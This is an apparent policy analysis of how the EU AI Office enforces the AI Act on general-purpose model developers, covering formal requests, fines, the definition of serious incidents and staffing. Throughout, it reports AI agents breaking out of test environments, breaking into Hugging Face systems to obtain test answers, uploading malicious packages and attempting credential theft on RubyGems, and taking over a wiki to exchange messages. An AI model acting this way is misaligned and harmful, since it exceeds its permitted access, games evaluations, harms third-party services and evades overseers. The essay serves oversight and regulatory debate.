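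The Commission says the talks were meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, but its account gives no example of a practice that improved.

### From talks to formal requests

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission has had since August and can use in sequence. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can run its own evaluation of the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In the testing example, officials who doubted the company's two days of tests could run their own in French.

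The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €500 million in annual revenue, both limits are €15 million. That is about 11 days' revenue, compared with about 18 hours' revenue for one violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set, on safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the compliance dialogues.

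The second set should be fairly easy to evaluate, because anyone can check the companies' websites and count how many publish a summary after receiving a request. If most do, formal requests will have worked where an offer of talks had not. However, the change would be in documents, which mostly concern copyright.

The AI Office also gave companies a reason to join the talks, because it apparently didn't send formal requests to developers that had published no summary but were talking to officials. That makes sense if the talks soon lead to a summary. If they don't, a company could use them to put off a formal request.

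According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, the safety requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers keep models in environments the models can't break out of. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes the inquiry as an investigation into the hacks.

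In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The new powers have clearly changed what the regulator does. Before August, officials who received an inadequate answer could only ask again. Now a company that ignores or misleads them risks a fine. It's less clear that the powers have changed what developers do. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

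### More disclosure, but is it safer?

Developers became more open about their failures in the second half of 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR investigate it. In September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching more than 140,000 of its own test runs.

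Some of this could make practice safer. A developer that searches its test runs may find that its test environments leak, and can then fix them. But a framework for reporting incidents faster doesn't prevent the next incident. An outsider would learn more from seeing whether models could still reach the internet when OpenAI repeated the same kind of test.

OpenAI promised stronger safeguards when it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI übernimmt Verantwortung für KI-Hackerangriff*), and paused a large training run in August while it strengthened them. Anthropic changed its security practices after its own incidents. It is hard to tell whether EU law caused these changes. OpenAI made its promise before the Commission could fine anyone, by August it was also facing an investigation in California, and both companies had received a lot of bad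 publicity. A change made only in Europe would point to EU law, but a company can hardly contain its models more carefully for one continent.

The Commission asked again in November, which is a small piece of evidence that the talks and the first formal requests had not given it a full account of what the companies had changed.

A comparison with Australia suggests that the legal duty may have affected disclosure. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face incident much more promptly. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose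 AI*, 2025). However, the Hugging Face incident was bigger and its victim had already noticed it, and OpenAI's record on smaller incidents in Europe is worse.

### Which incidents count as serious

A developer must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which depends on the harm that results. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

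- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is easier to apply to a crash or a poisoning than to an AI agent that gets into a company's computers and copies files. Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show the difficulty.

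| Incident | What is known about its effects | Formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software registry, May | Four days without new registrations, more than 500 malicious files removed | No |
| A German-language wiki, spring | Agents took it over and used it to exchange messages | Apparently not |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents broke into live systems to find the answers to a test | Yes |

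Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no deaths or injuries and arguably none of the other listed harms. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

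OpenAI did report the incident, so the definition can't have been the only influence. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky when the law is unclear. OpenAI could also hardly have kept the incident secret, because about a week before it took responsibility, Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked Hugging Face.

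RubyGems is a better test because outsiders didn't know OpenAI was involved until a group of researchers worked it out and published their findings on 11 September. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but only for "benign tasks" such as retrieving public information, and said it couldn't confirm the attempt to exploit a flaw.

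The registry's operator had to stop accepting new users for four days (The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*). That may well count as serious, but a four-day disruption is hard to call irreversible, even if a software registry counts as critical infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore have a reasonable legal argument for not reporting the incident. The company might also have known too little about it to report it earlier.

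A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that, a week after the researchers published, OpenAI had still not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* concluded that the company might be reading the duty fairly narrowly. The article also reported that OpenAI hadn't filed a report on the wiki. Hennis had written ten days earlier that OpenAI had filed one, but Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because its reporter was in direct contact with the Commission.

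If this is technical evasion, it differs from the French employers' arguments about pilots, because outsiders can't dispute the company's reading of the law until they learn about the incident. OpenAI kept the wiki incident secret while it dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. The threat of a large fine has little effect when the regulator doesn't know about an incident.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is also disputed. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't apply to a model that escapes during a test. A Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

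No court has settled the point. The exemption seems easier to claim for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack than for the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The official's reading is awkward because a developer would have no duty to contain a model during a test until the containment had failed. The lawyers' reading is worse for safety because it would leave out the period when a developer knows least about what a new model can do.

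The Code's rules on near misses could fill part of the gap. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and may have to update its safety framework or model report because of them. So the AI Office could learn about an incident like RubyGems from an updated model report, even without an incident report. But the developer would first have to decide that the near miss had undermined its own argument.

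Incidents that involve many agents over several weeks may be even harder to fit into the rules. The wiki case had no single moment when something broke. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found a similar problem in draft guidance for providers and users of high-risk AI systems, who are a different group. The draft assumed that one system causes an incident and that it happens once.

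A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, regardless of the harm caused. It would have covered the Hugging Face incident and, if the researchers are right, the RubyGems one. It would also give the AI Office many more reports to read, some of them trivial.

### Talking first with a small staff

The Commission argues that talks let it assess whether developers comply and clear up questions about what the rules require. It plans to continue the talks, and perhaps hold more, while using its formal powers where talks aren't enough. Regnier said in August that the dialogue would continue alongside the requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

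There is a good case for compliance talks. The companies know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and engineers will probably explain more in a technical meeting than lawyers will in a formal reply. The definition of a serious incident is unclear, so fining a company for misreading it could lead to years in court. Telling all developers which incidents the Office expects them to report would be quicker.

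Christoph also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In the first year, the Commission opened several cases under it and imposed no fines, but he thinks the platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission started asking questions. He gives no figures for this, so it may be only an impression. He also warns that if the first talks with AI developers produce vague assurances, the companies will conclude that the Office doesn't want a confrontation.

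The critics mainly worry that the AI Office depends on what developers say about themselves. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They called for the Office to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals where necessary, and to be able to verify developers' claims about test results and computing power. METR had been unable to check Anthropic's figures on computing power, but the AI Office, unlike METR, has legal powers to demand evidence.

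The AI Office may not have enough staff to use those powers. The EU added 38 people to the Office in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, had recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. As an advocacy group, it may well ask for more than the Office needs, but reviewing one safety case for Google DeepMind took outside experts about four person-months, and developers now release several advanced models a year.

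A calculation with invented numbers shows why enforcement staff matter as much as the size of the fine. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual revenue is deciding whether to delay a launch for extra tests, at a cost of €40 million. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the company cares only about money and expects the maximum fine, it will delay only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than about 7%. If it expects a fine of €60 million instead, the chance has to exceed 67%. The company is unlikely to think the chance is that high if enforcement consists of a few officials reading reports it wrote itself.

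The AI Office can get some information from other people. It has an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about the developer (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). But the complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties of model developers. The researchers who exposed the RubyGems attack could have written to the Office, but they had no formal way to complain unless they also belonged to one of those groups. This gap seems strange, since outsiders found an incident that the developer hadn't reported.

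If a developer offers commitments to address a serious risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can also make them legally binding and then drop the matter, which suits its preference for talks. At present OpenAI can rewrite its new framework for reporting incidents whenever it likes. If it offered the framework as a commitment, with a deadline and a clear rule about near misses, the AI Office could enforce a specific promise without having to argue about what "serious" means.
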